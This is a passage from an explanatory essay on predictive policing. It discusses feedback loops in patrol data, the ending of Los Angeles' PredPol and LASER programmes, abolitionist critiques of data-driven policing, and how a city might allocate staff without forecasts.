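Peduto suggested that Pittsburgh's hot spots might need a social worker or an outreach team more than a patrol. Social workers would add few discovered crimes to police records, so their visits would be less likely to lead to more patrols. But if the city used their case records to plan further visits, it could create a similar feedback loop for social services, with more need recorded wherever staff had already been.

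Abolitionists object to data-driven policing itself, not only to faulty data. The LPE Project's *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform* describes it as a method of racial and social control, and argues that Los Angeles police used reform to absorb criticism and expand its use. On this view, removing the feedback loop would only make the method of control more accurate. Just Tech's *Police Technology and the Danger of Reform* adds that reformers once promoted LASER as a model for other police forces.

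Los Angeles gives this argument some support. The police dropped PredPol and announced a new data-driven policy in the same month, and the new policy kept hot spot maps. But public pressure and the inspector general's review had helped to expose how little the department knew about its own programmes, and LASER ended soon after the review. Oversight there seems to have been better at ending particular programmes than at changing how the department chose where to patrol.

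A city that bans forecasts must still decide where to send staff. It can inspect every restaurant kitchen on a fixed schedule, as Chicago largely does, but police can't patrol every street equally often without moving officers away from places with serious violence. If officers only answered calls, they would no longer generate the patrol records that justify more patrols, but neighbourhoods where people are reluctant to call would still get less help.
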